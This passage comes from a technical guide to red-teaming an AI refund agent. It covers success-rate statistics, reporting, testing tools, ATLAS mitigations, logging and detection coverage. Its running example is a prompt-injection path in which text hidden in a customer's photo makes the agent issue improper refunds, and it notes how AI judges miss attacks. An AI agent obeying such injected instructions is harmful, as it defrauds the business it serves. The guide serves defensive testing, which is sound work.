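The same formula shows what a series of failures can rule out. The upper 95% bound is the success rate at which the team would have had only a 5% chance of seeing no successes at all:

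(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 150 failures, the bound is about 2%, and dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Some researchers use a two-sided interval, which gives 2.4% for 150 failures and is why Saban's bound for 140 failed attacks was 2.6%. With either method, an attack that failed every time in testing may still work occasionally. If 320 malicious tickets a year reached the refund agent, it would obey about six of them at a 2% success rate.

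The plan uses 30 testers because, if none of them gets a refund, the upper bound on the success rate is 9.5%, just under the 10% at which staff approval becomes worthwhile. The table shows three possible results. The ranges in the last two rows use Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples than the usual textbook formula.

| Testers who get a refund | 95% range for attackers | Yearly loss | What the retailer should do |
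|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | Up to 9.5% | Up to £5,700 | Leave approval as it is |
| 2 of 30 (7%) | 2% to 21% | £1,100 to £12,800 | Recruit more testers, or decide without a clear answer |
| 11 of 30 (37%) | 22% to 54% | £13,100 to £32,700 | Introduce staff approval |

These ranges reflect only chance variation. They do not account for errors in the estimates of 400 attackers and £150, or for any difference in skill between the testers and the retailer's real attackers.

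### When attempts are not independent

Sending a model the same message 150 times gives the team a lot of information about how it responds to that message, but very little about how it responds to others. If the team has set the model to choose the most likely word every time, the 150 answers may be almost identical, and the test is then little better than a single attempt.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of attempts:

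effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of times the team sends each message, and ρ is the correlation between repeats, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). Suppose the team sends 15 messages ten times each and all 150 attempts fail. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number of attempts is about 27, and the upper bound is roughly 10%, compared with 2% if the attempts were independent. If ρ is 1, there are only 15 effective attempts and the bound is 18%. The team can't estimate ρ when every attempt fails, so it is more cautious to count messages than attempts. Testing more messages is usually a better use of the budget than repeating the same ones more often.

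People also vary in skill. If only one attacker in ten can write text that works, a team of five typical testers has a 59% chance of including nobody who can, however many tickets they send. With 30 testers, that chance falls to 4%. The testers also have to work separately, because once one of them shares a successful message, the others' results provide no new information.

### Reporting the results

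The report should give the number of successes and attempts, not just a percentage. For the refund desk, the main result might read: "11 of 30 testers (37%; 95% range 22% to 54%) got at least one improper refund within 20 tickets, using only a customer's access." If the 20-ticket limit were left out, a reader could easily mistake 37% for the success rate of a single ticket. The report should also give the date, the model version and settings, the number of different messages, and the instructions the testers received.

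The report on the exercise should also explain who or what judged whether attacks succeeded. Many automated tests use a second language model as the judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites an experiment in which the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points when only the style of the answers changed.

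False alarms can do as much damage when successes are rare. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successes but also flags 3% of failures. The measured success rate will be 4.7%, and more than 60% of the flagged attempts will actually be failures. The refund desk avoids this by using payment records. A team that must rely on a judge should have people check a sample of its decisions, including some attempts it marked as failures.

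The report should map each finding fully to the catalogue, including the procedure, and record the evidence, the step at which the attack stopped and any alert it set off. It should cover failed test cases in the same way so that the next team knows someone tried them. Messages that worked should be kept in a separate file with restricted access, because they remain usable until the retailer fixes the weakness.

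### What the tools automate

MITRE's Caldera runs scripted attacks on computer networks using ATT&CK techniques, and its Arsenal plugin adds some ATLAS techniques. The Secure AI project has written scripts, called playbooks, for setting up and running a test. Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak send attacks to language models and the applications built on them.

| Tool | What it automates | State in 2026 | What the team must add |
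|---|---|---|---|
| Caldera | Commands on test machines, and the record of what they did | Active; joined the Apache Incubator in December 2025 | AI techniques |
| Arsenal | Finding model files and services on a network, and attacking image classifiers | Abilities date from June 2023; not a default Caldera plugin | Everything to do with prompts and agents |
| Secure AI playbooks | Prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with a choice of model | In May, MITRE was still planning the public release | The refund tool and its records |
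| PyRIT | Sending, rewording and scoring attacks over several turns, and logging them | Version 1.2.1 | ATLAS labels and evidence of what an agent did |
| garak | Scans with more than 190 ready-made probes | Version 0.18.0 | ATLAS labels and attacks specific to the application |

Caldera suits the retailer's third path, in which a malicious package searches the build server for a payment key. The Apache Software Foundation's *Caldera Project Incubation Status* lists testing detections among Caldera's uses. MITRE strongly advises against exposing the Caldera server to the internet, since it has only basic security features and needed a patch for a vulnerability in February 2025.

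Arsenal is too old for testing the refund agent. Its instructions still call for a 2018 or 2020 version of Ubuntu, and the repository index Ecosyste.ms recorded no change to its code between August 2023 and November 2024. Its attacks on image classifiers could still help a team that runs one on its own servers.

The Secure AI playbooks come closest to what the retailer needs. In *Secure AI v2* (2025), the Center for Threat-Informed Defense said it aimed to turn ATLAS into structured playbooks. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported that the first code used Ansible, a common tool for automating computer setup, and that MITRE intended to publish it on the ATLAS GitHub page and build Caldera plugins from it. A team should check that page before writing its own playbooks.

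PyRIT can help the two specialists try many more messages than they could type. It has a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python framework. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT runs, scores and logs conversations well, but cannot observe on its own which tools an agent uses. PyRIT reads the agent's reply, so the retailer would have to match PyRIT's log with the refund tool's. PyRIT also has no list of techniques, so the team would have to do the mapping itself.

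The evaluation's criticism of PyRIT's built-in connections already looks dated. In June the Alliance described them as limited to Azure, OpenAI and generic web addresses. The current version also connects to Anthropic, Google and others, and can operate a website through a browser, which would let it fill in the retailer's ticket form. Microsoft has also built PyRIT into its Foundry platform, in a service it released as a public preview (Microsoft, 2025).

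A team can use garak to run the same broad scan after each update and check whether anything has become worse. By default, garak collects only five answers per prompt, so it has about a 10% chance of catching a prompt that works 2% of the time. Its probes carry labels from OWASP's list for language models, the software-weakness catalogue CWE and a few other schemes. NVIDIA does not name ATLAS among them, so somebody has to match the probes to ATLAS techniques by hand.

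### Lessons from practice

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards to the attack, as the retailer did when it built its paths. They also found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system.

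One of the five case studies in "Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" describes a flaw in an application that used AI to process videos. The application contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library, and a specially made file could make it reveal details of internal systems. Testers who only sent prompts to the model would have missed this flaw. All three techniques listed for the case come from ATT&CK.

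Two other cases had no attacker. In one, testers played distressed users who turned to a chatbot for help. In the other, they gave an image generator a set of prompts, 50 times each, to see whether it made bosses male and secretaries female. Such problems can harm people, but ATLAS barely covers them. The only ATLAS identifier in both records is the one for access through an API.

Microsoft's lessons come from its own experience rather than a comparison of methods, but they are consistent with the wider literature on at least one point. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who adapted to recent defences got past them more than 90% of the time, although the reported success rates of fixed attacks against the same defences were near zero.

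The advice on choosing a model to write the attacks is less settled. Srivastava and colleagues prefer older models because they are less likely to refuse. But in experiments by Feffer and colleagues, a frontier model produced more successful attacks than a small open one. Trying both is safer.

Ren and colleagues interviewed 15 red-teamers, 11 of whom had high expectations of automated tools but did not rely on the available ones because they found them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The sample is small, and the interviews predate the current versions of PyRIT and garak.

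### Does a catalogue narrow testers' imagination?

Testers who work from a list may stop looking when they reach the end of it. Ren and colleagues describe a social media company where four people each monitored a set of keywords and never discussed anything beyond the list. An exercise like that can also reassure people more than it should. Feffer and Sinha (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

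No published study appears to have compared the findings of testers given a catalogue with those of testers free to test as they liked. The closest is by Feffer and colleagues, who changed only the instructions given to an automated attacker. They adapted instructions from five real exercises to three kinds of harm, naming each harm broadly (such as "physical harm"), more narrowly, or as one specific example. The attacker made 22,500 attempts to get harmful content out of five models.

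| Instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad harm | 18.3% |
| Narrower harm | 16.1% |
| One specific example of harm | 17.3% |
| With worked examples of attacks | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |

Narrowing the target had a small overall effect, which depended on the harm. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, while broad ones worked best for physical harm, especially against the well-defended model GLM-5.2, where the success rate fell from 13.9% to 5.3% when the instructions named a particular poison. The gap between instructions with and without worked examples was larger, but only certain sets of instructions included examples, and other features of those sets may explain the gap.

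If the result carries over to people, testers should read ATLAS case studies, which are worked examples, as well as the definitions of techniques. It may well not carry over, because the attacker was a language model and the targets only produced text. A success rate also does not show how many different weaknesses the attacker found. The broader point, that instructions help determine what an exercise can discover, is better supported. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that nobody told the testers to look for.

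Testers left to choose their own attacks tend to try what they already know. Srivastava and colleagues summarise a Software Engineering Institute report that found most red-teaming of generative AI concentrates narrowly on jailbreaks and similar prompt attacks, with little threat modelling. ATLAS widens the search for these testers because it includes methods such as poisoned packages and stolen credentials, which a prompt specialist might never consider.

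The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the catalogue as the whole test plan, and the team can deal with much of the rest of it by doing the work in the right order. The refund desk's two specialists should search for attacks before they see the list of test cases, then use ATLAS to look for what they missed. The team can record which findings came from the search and which from the list. If the specialists keep finding attacks that aren't on the list, the team should allow more time for the search in the next exercise.

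## Choosing defences and measuring coverage

A defender can usually intervene at several points on an attack path. On the refund desk's first path, a customer hides instructions in a photo, the agent follows them and the refund tool pays. The retailer could filter the text in photos, limit the attacker's attempts or restrict what the tool will pay. It can compare these options using the estimate of about £23,100 a year for attackers who send up to 20 tickets each. The effects in the table are invented.

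| Defence | Assumed effect | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | £23,100 |
| Filter for injected text | Chance of a successful injection falls from 5% to 2.5% per ticket | £14,300 |
| Limit of five tickets per account | Each attacker gets 5 tries instead of 20 | £8,100 |
| Refund tool checks each order against the policy | Chance that the tool pays falls from 75% to 15% | £4,600 |
| Ticket limit and policy check together | Both of the above | £1,600 |

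The filter halves each ticket's chance of success but cuts the loss by only 38%, because an attacker who fails can try again. The policy check does better because rewording the ticket doesn't change the age of the order. It also catches improper refunds that the agent requests by mistake, with no attacker involved.

### What ATLAS recommends

The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 37 mitigations, up from 26 in September 2025. A mitigation can apply in up to six phases of a system's life, from Business and Data Understanding to Monitoring and Maintenance. Each link from a mitigation to a technique has its own short explanation.

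The number of linked mitigations varies widely, even along a single path.

| Path | Technique | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden instructions | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | 0 |
| | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | 3 |
| | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | 12 |
| 3. Malicious package | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software (AML.T0010.001) | 3 |
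| | Malicious Package (AML.T0011.001) | 5 |
| | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) | 0 |
| | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | 2 |

A team that looks up only indirect prompt injection will miss four mitigations, including Generative AI Guardrails, that ATLAS links only to the parent technique. About a third of all techniques and sub-techniques have no linked mitigation, though defences may still exist. For example, the retailer's best fix for path 3 is to take the payment key off the build server, but ATLAS has no mitigation for Unsecured Credentials, so the team would have to look under the ATT&CK version, T1552. ATLAS also doesn't link its limit on model queries (AML.M0004) to prompt injection, although a similar limit on tickets would cut the loss on path 1 by almost two-thirds.

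Some entries give much more specific advice than others. Encrypt Sensitive Information (AML.M0012) is a single sentence, while Memory Hardening (AML.M0031) lists controls for an agent's stored memories and names open-source tools that implement them. Most fall in between, and the team has to adapt them.

The mitigation Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (AML.M0030) involves blocking automatic tool use, or asking the user to confirm, once untrusted data reaches the model. Every ticket at the refund desk is untrusted, so blocking automatic tool use would leave the agent with little to do. Asking the user to confirm would be worse, because the user may be the attacker. A staff member has to approve the refund instead.

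Under Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (AML.M0029), MITRE recommends more oversight for actions with serious consequences and accepts that minor, repetitive ones may need little. It leaves the team to decide how much oversight a £200 refund needs. Nguyen and colleagues warn that reviewers who receive too many requests start approving them without looking, and that some systems approve a request automatically when nobody answers in time. The retailer should therefore send staff only the riskier refunds and reject any of those that nobody reviews in time.

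Both entries list Deployment as their only phase, as do the three on agents' permissions. But a developer can give an agent a new tool a year after launch, so the team should check these settings after every such change.

### SAFE-AI and NIST's security controls

Many organisations, including US federal agencies, already manage security with NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and enhancements. MITRE's SAFE-AI report links threats in ATLAS to these controls, so a security team can handle AI threats within its existing process. The chain below applies this approach to the refund desk and is not taken from SAFE-AI.

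1. **Threat:** an injected instruction makes the agent issue a refund (AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0053).
2. **Mitigation:** the agent gets only the permissions its task requires (Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration, AML.M0026).
3. **Control:** AC-6, Least Privilege, requires the same for users and for programs acting on their behalf.
4. **Implementation:** the refund tool lets the agent refund only the order named in the ticket, up to £200.
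5. **Evidence:** an assessor reads the tool's settings, then has the agent request a refund on another customer's order and checks that the tool refuses.

The link to AC-6 gives the work an owner and a place in the next audit. But the retailer could satisfy the control and still lose money, because an attacker can misuse a permission that the agent legitimately needs. The team still has to check whether the attack path works with the control in place.

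### Logs for AI systems

Preventive measures sometimes fail, and the retailer then needs records that show what happened.

| What to keep | At the refund desk | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and other inputs | The ticket and photo exactly as the agent received them | What the attacker sent |
| Retrieved documents | The policy passages the agent read, with their versions | Whether an edited document caused the refund |
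| Tool calls | The order, the amount, the agent's identity and the tool's response | What the agent did and with whose permission |
| Model and configuration versions | The model, its instructions and the refund rules in force | Whether a failed replay means that the weakness is gone |
| Outputs | The agent's reply to the customer | What the customer saw |

AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) covers most of this, including the intermediate steps of an agent's work, which are important because the agent's final answer may show no sign of the attack. It does not mention model versions. These matter when a company rents its model, because the provider may update it between the attack and the investigation.

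All these records need a shared ticket number so that an investigator can put them in order. The agent should not be able to edit them. They will contain customers' personal details and attack text that may still work, so the retailer should restrict access and set a deletion date.

An attack by an AI agent can produce more records than people can read. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the July 2026 intrusion. It used its own language-model agents for the analysis because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked the attack material. A team that plans to use a model in an investigation should check beforehand whether the model will process such logs.

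### Detection in ATT&CK and ATLAS

An attack can be recorded in a log without anyone noticing it. ATT&CK helps defenders notice attacks by providing detection strategies, which are general approaches to spotting a technique. Each strategy contains analytics, which describe more precisely what to look for and refer to the types of record needed, called data components. By MITRE's count, the Enterprise section of version 20 has 703 strategies, 1,770 analytics and 106 data components. That is nearly one strategy for each of its 706 techniques and sub-techniques.

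The consultancy Arctiq traces one example from Valid Accounts (T1078) to strategy DET0560, then to analytic AN1543 and finally to event 4624, which Windows records when someone logs on. Monitoring this event would help detect an intruder who logged on to the retailer's build server with a stolen password. It would not help with the last step of path 3, because a thief who uses the payment key from outside never logs on to the retailer's computers. The payment provider's records might show the key in use from an unfamiliar address.

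ATLAS has no equivalent of these strategies and analytics. Its closest entry, AI Telemetry Logging, says logs can help identify unsafe prompts but gives no pattern to search for. A team can check ATT&CK's new entry for indirect prompt injection (T1698), but will probably have to write most of the detection rules for its agent.

Ordinary detection rules can catch much of an attack on an AI system. Elastic matched the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to its existing rules and labelled them with eight ATT&CK entries and three from ATLAS. Many of the rules detect familiar signs of intrusion, such as a data-processing program suddenly opening a command shell. Elastic recommends keeping the most important rules on even when an approved AI agent triggers them. Elastic publishes its rules but sells the security software that runs them, and it does not claim complete coverage. It worked from public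 accounts and mock data, so its analysis does not show that the rules would have stopped the real attack.

### When the same behaviour can be benign or hostile

The refund tool receives much the same request whether a ticket is honest or malicious. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls a technique "ambiguous" when its observable traces are not enough to determine intent. (Antonia Feffer, who works on detection at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, or CTID, is not the Feffer of the red-teaming studies.) The paper's example is System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016). An intruder looks up a computer's network settings to find a way further in, while an administrator does so to fix a connection.

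Defenders therefore need context, which MITRE CTID's *Context to Determine Intent* divides into three levels. For a refund, technique-level context could be details of the request, such as the age of the order. Chain-level context could be what came before the request, such as a photo containing instructions. Peripheral-level context comes from outside, such as a warning from another retailer about a fraud group.

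Suppose the agent issues 20,000 refunds a year and 12 of them result from hidden instructions. The table compares three possible alerts, again with invented figures.

| Alert when | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issues any refund | 12 | 19,988 | 0.06% |
| The refund matches no policy rule | 11 | 209 | 5% |
| The refund matches no policy rule and the photo contains text addressed to an assistant | 9 | 9 | 50% |

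The first alert detects the technique every time but is useless. The third is accurate enough that staff can investigate every alert, but it misses three attacks.

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) distinguishes between precision, which is how well a signal separates malicious activity from normal activity, and robustness, which is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid. Looking for text in the photo improves precision, but the attacker can disguise the text. The policy mismatch is more robust because the attacker wants an improper refund. The retailer could use the third alert to call someone immediately and review the remaining policy mismatches once a week.

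Context also determines which logs are worth collecting. MITRE CTID's *Minimum Telemetry Requirements* recommends finding the narrowest set of data that can still detect an ambiguous technique. When several sources would work, MITRE CTID's *Telemetry Confidence Scoring* ranks them on seven measures, including noise, robustness and cost. MITRE CTID (2026) suggests starting with one or two techniques and tracking changes in false alarms, missed detections and analysts' workload.

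### What a coverage figure leaves out

Suppose a team's threat model contains 12 relevant techniques and the team has tested 9 of them. It can report 75% coverage of techniques. But the team knows of 60 procedures for those 12 techniques and its tests used only 14, so it has covered 23% of the known procedures.

Neither figure includes the test results. If the defences blocked 6 of the 14 procedures, detected 4 and missed 4, the team has evidence of a working defence against 10 of the 60, or 17%. If researchers published 20 more procedures, the 23% would fall to 18%, although the system would be no weaker than before. A count of procedures can also be misleading because ten of them might be minor rewordings of one message.

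Feffer proposes counting implementations, which are behaviourally distinct ways of carrying out a technique. For example, an intruder can create a scheduled task in Windows through PowerShell or by editing the registry directly. These methods leave different traces and count as separate implementations, but renaming the task does not create a new one. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, its coverage is 2 out of 8. A team could count attacks on an agent similarly, treating text in a photo, a policy document and a tool's response as separate implementations.

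Teams often show coverage as a coloured matrix, such as in the ATLAS Navigator, with green for covered techniques. A green cell may stand for one weak rule or fifty good ones. The colours also don't show how techniques combine into attacks. Suppose a matrix lists 12 techniques, which form four separate attack paths of three steps each. A team with strong defences against 9 techniques would have a matrix that is 75% green, but could still leave one path completely open. If another team defended against only 4 techniques, one on each path, its matrix would be 33% green even though every path had a defence.

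### Evidence from endpoint security products

The best evidence about coverage figures comes from ordinary computer security. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) examined detection rules from three commercial products. The rules dated from October 2022, and each had at least one ATT&CK label. The researchers counted a technique as covered if a product had any rule for it, and ignored sub-techniques.

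| Product | Labelled rules | Share of 191 techniques covered | Share covered by high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |

The last column counts only rules that their developers scored as high or critical risk. Analysts are more likely to act on these, and coverage falls by about half when the other rules are excluded. Sigma, a crowdsourced collection, covered 79% of techniques, but its coverage also fell when the researchers removed the less critical rules.

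Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the commercial products. The researchers read the technique descriptions and judged that 21 of these had no effective detection method. Another 13 targeted systems other than the computers these products monitor. A product that aimed for 100% coverage would therefore need rules that raise many false alarms or look for activity on systems it does not monitor.

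The labels were also inconsistent. The researchers found 37 threats, such as particular malware or hacking groups, that at least two products mentioned in their rules. Products often gave different technique labels to rules for the same threat, and the researchers considered many of the differing labels equally valid. One Splunk rule had six labels, so it could turn six cells green.

Virkud and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts but a poor measure of what a product can detect. They did not run attacks against the products, so we cannot tell from the study how many attacks a product would catch. Some general rules may also detect threats not named in their descriptions, and the rules are now four years old. These limitations make a coverage percentage look even less reliable.

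MITRE CTID's more recent *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a case study of 144 Sigma rules for Windows logs, also finds that ATT&CK labels alone do not show the depth or quality of detection. Feffer's team has built a calculator that scores Sigma rules for robustness, precision and coverage of implementations. Its data on log fields covers Windows Security events and Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool, so the calculator cannot yet assess rules for an AI agent's tool calls.

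No published study appears to have tested ATLAS-based coverage figures in this way. These figures are probably even less reliable, since ATLAS has no detection strategies and its list of techniques changes every month.

### The case for coverage maps

Coverage maps remain popular, and Feffer accepts that they are easy to communicate and useful for seeing where a team has mapped its rules. A manager can understand one quickly, and people who run different parts of a system can use it to divide up the work.

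A map's empty cells are more informative than its green ones. If every cell under Exfiltration is empty, the retailer probably has no rule for data leaving its systems, and somebody should check. A map can also show whether a team is making progress, provided the team keeps the same catalogue release and definition of coverage. But if a manager sets a target such as 90%, the easiest way to reach it is to write a weak rule for each empty cell.

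### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who receives a coverage percentage should ask for the information below.

| Ask for | What a good answer looks like |
|---|---|
| The meaning of "covered" | Separate figures for techniques tested, detected and mitigated |
| The denominator | The catalogue release, the relevant techniques and a reason for each exclusion |
| The procedures | How many distinct methods the team tried for each technique, and how many it knows of |
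| The results | How many attempts the defences blocked, detected and missed |
| The quality of detection | False alarms per week, and what an attacker would have to change to avoid each alert |
| The attack paths | At least one tested defence on every path to serious harm |
| The date and version | A test of the current model, instructions and tools |

The reviewer should also ask to see the evidence for two or three green cells. For AI Agent Tool Invocation at the refund desk, this would include the test ticket, the refund tool's record and the alert that staff received. If the team can produce only a rule with the right label, the cell should not be green.
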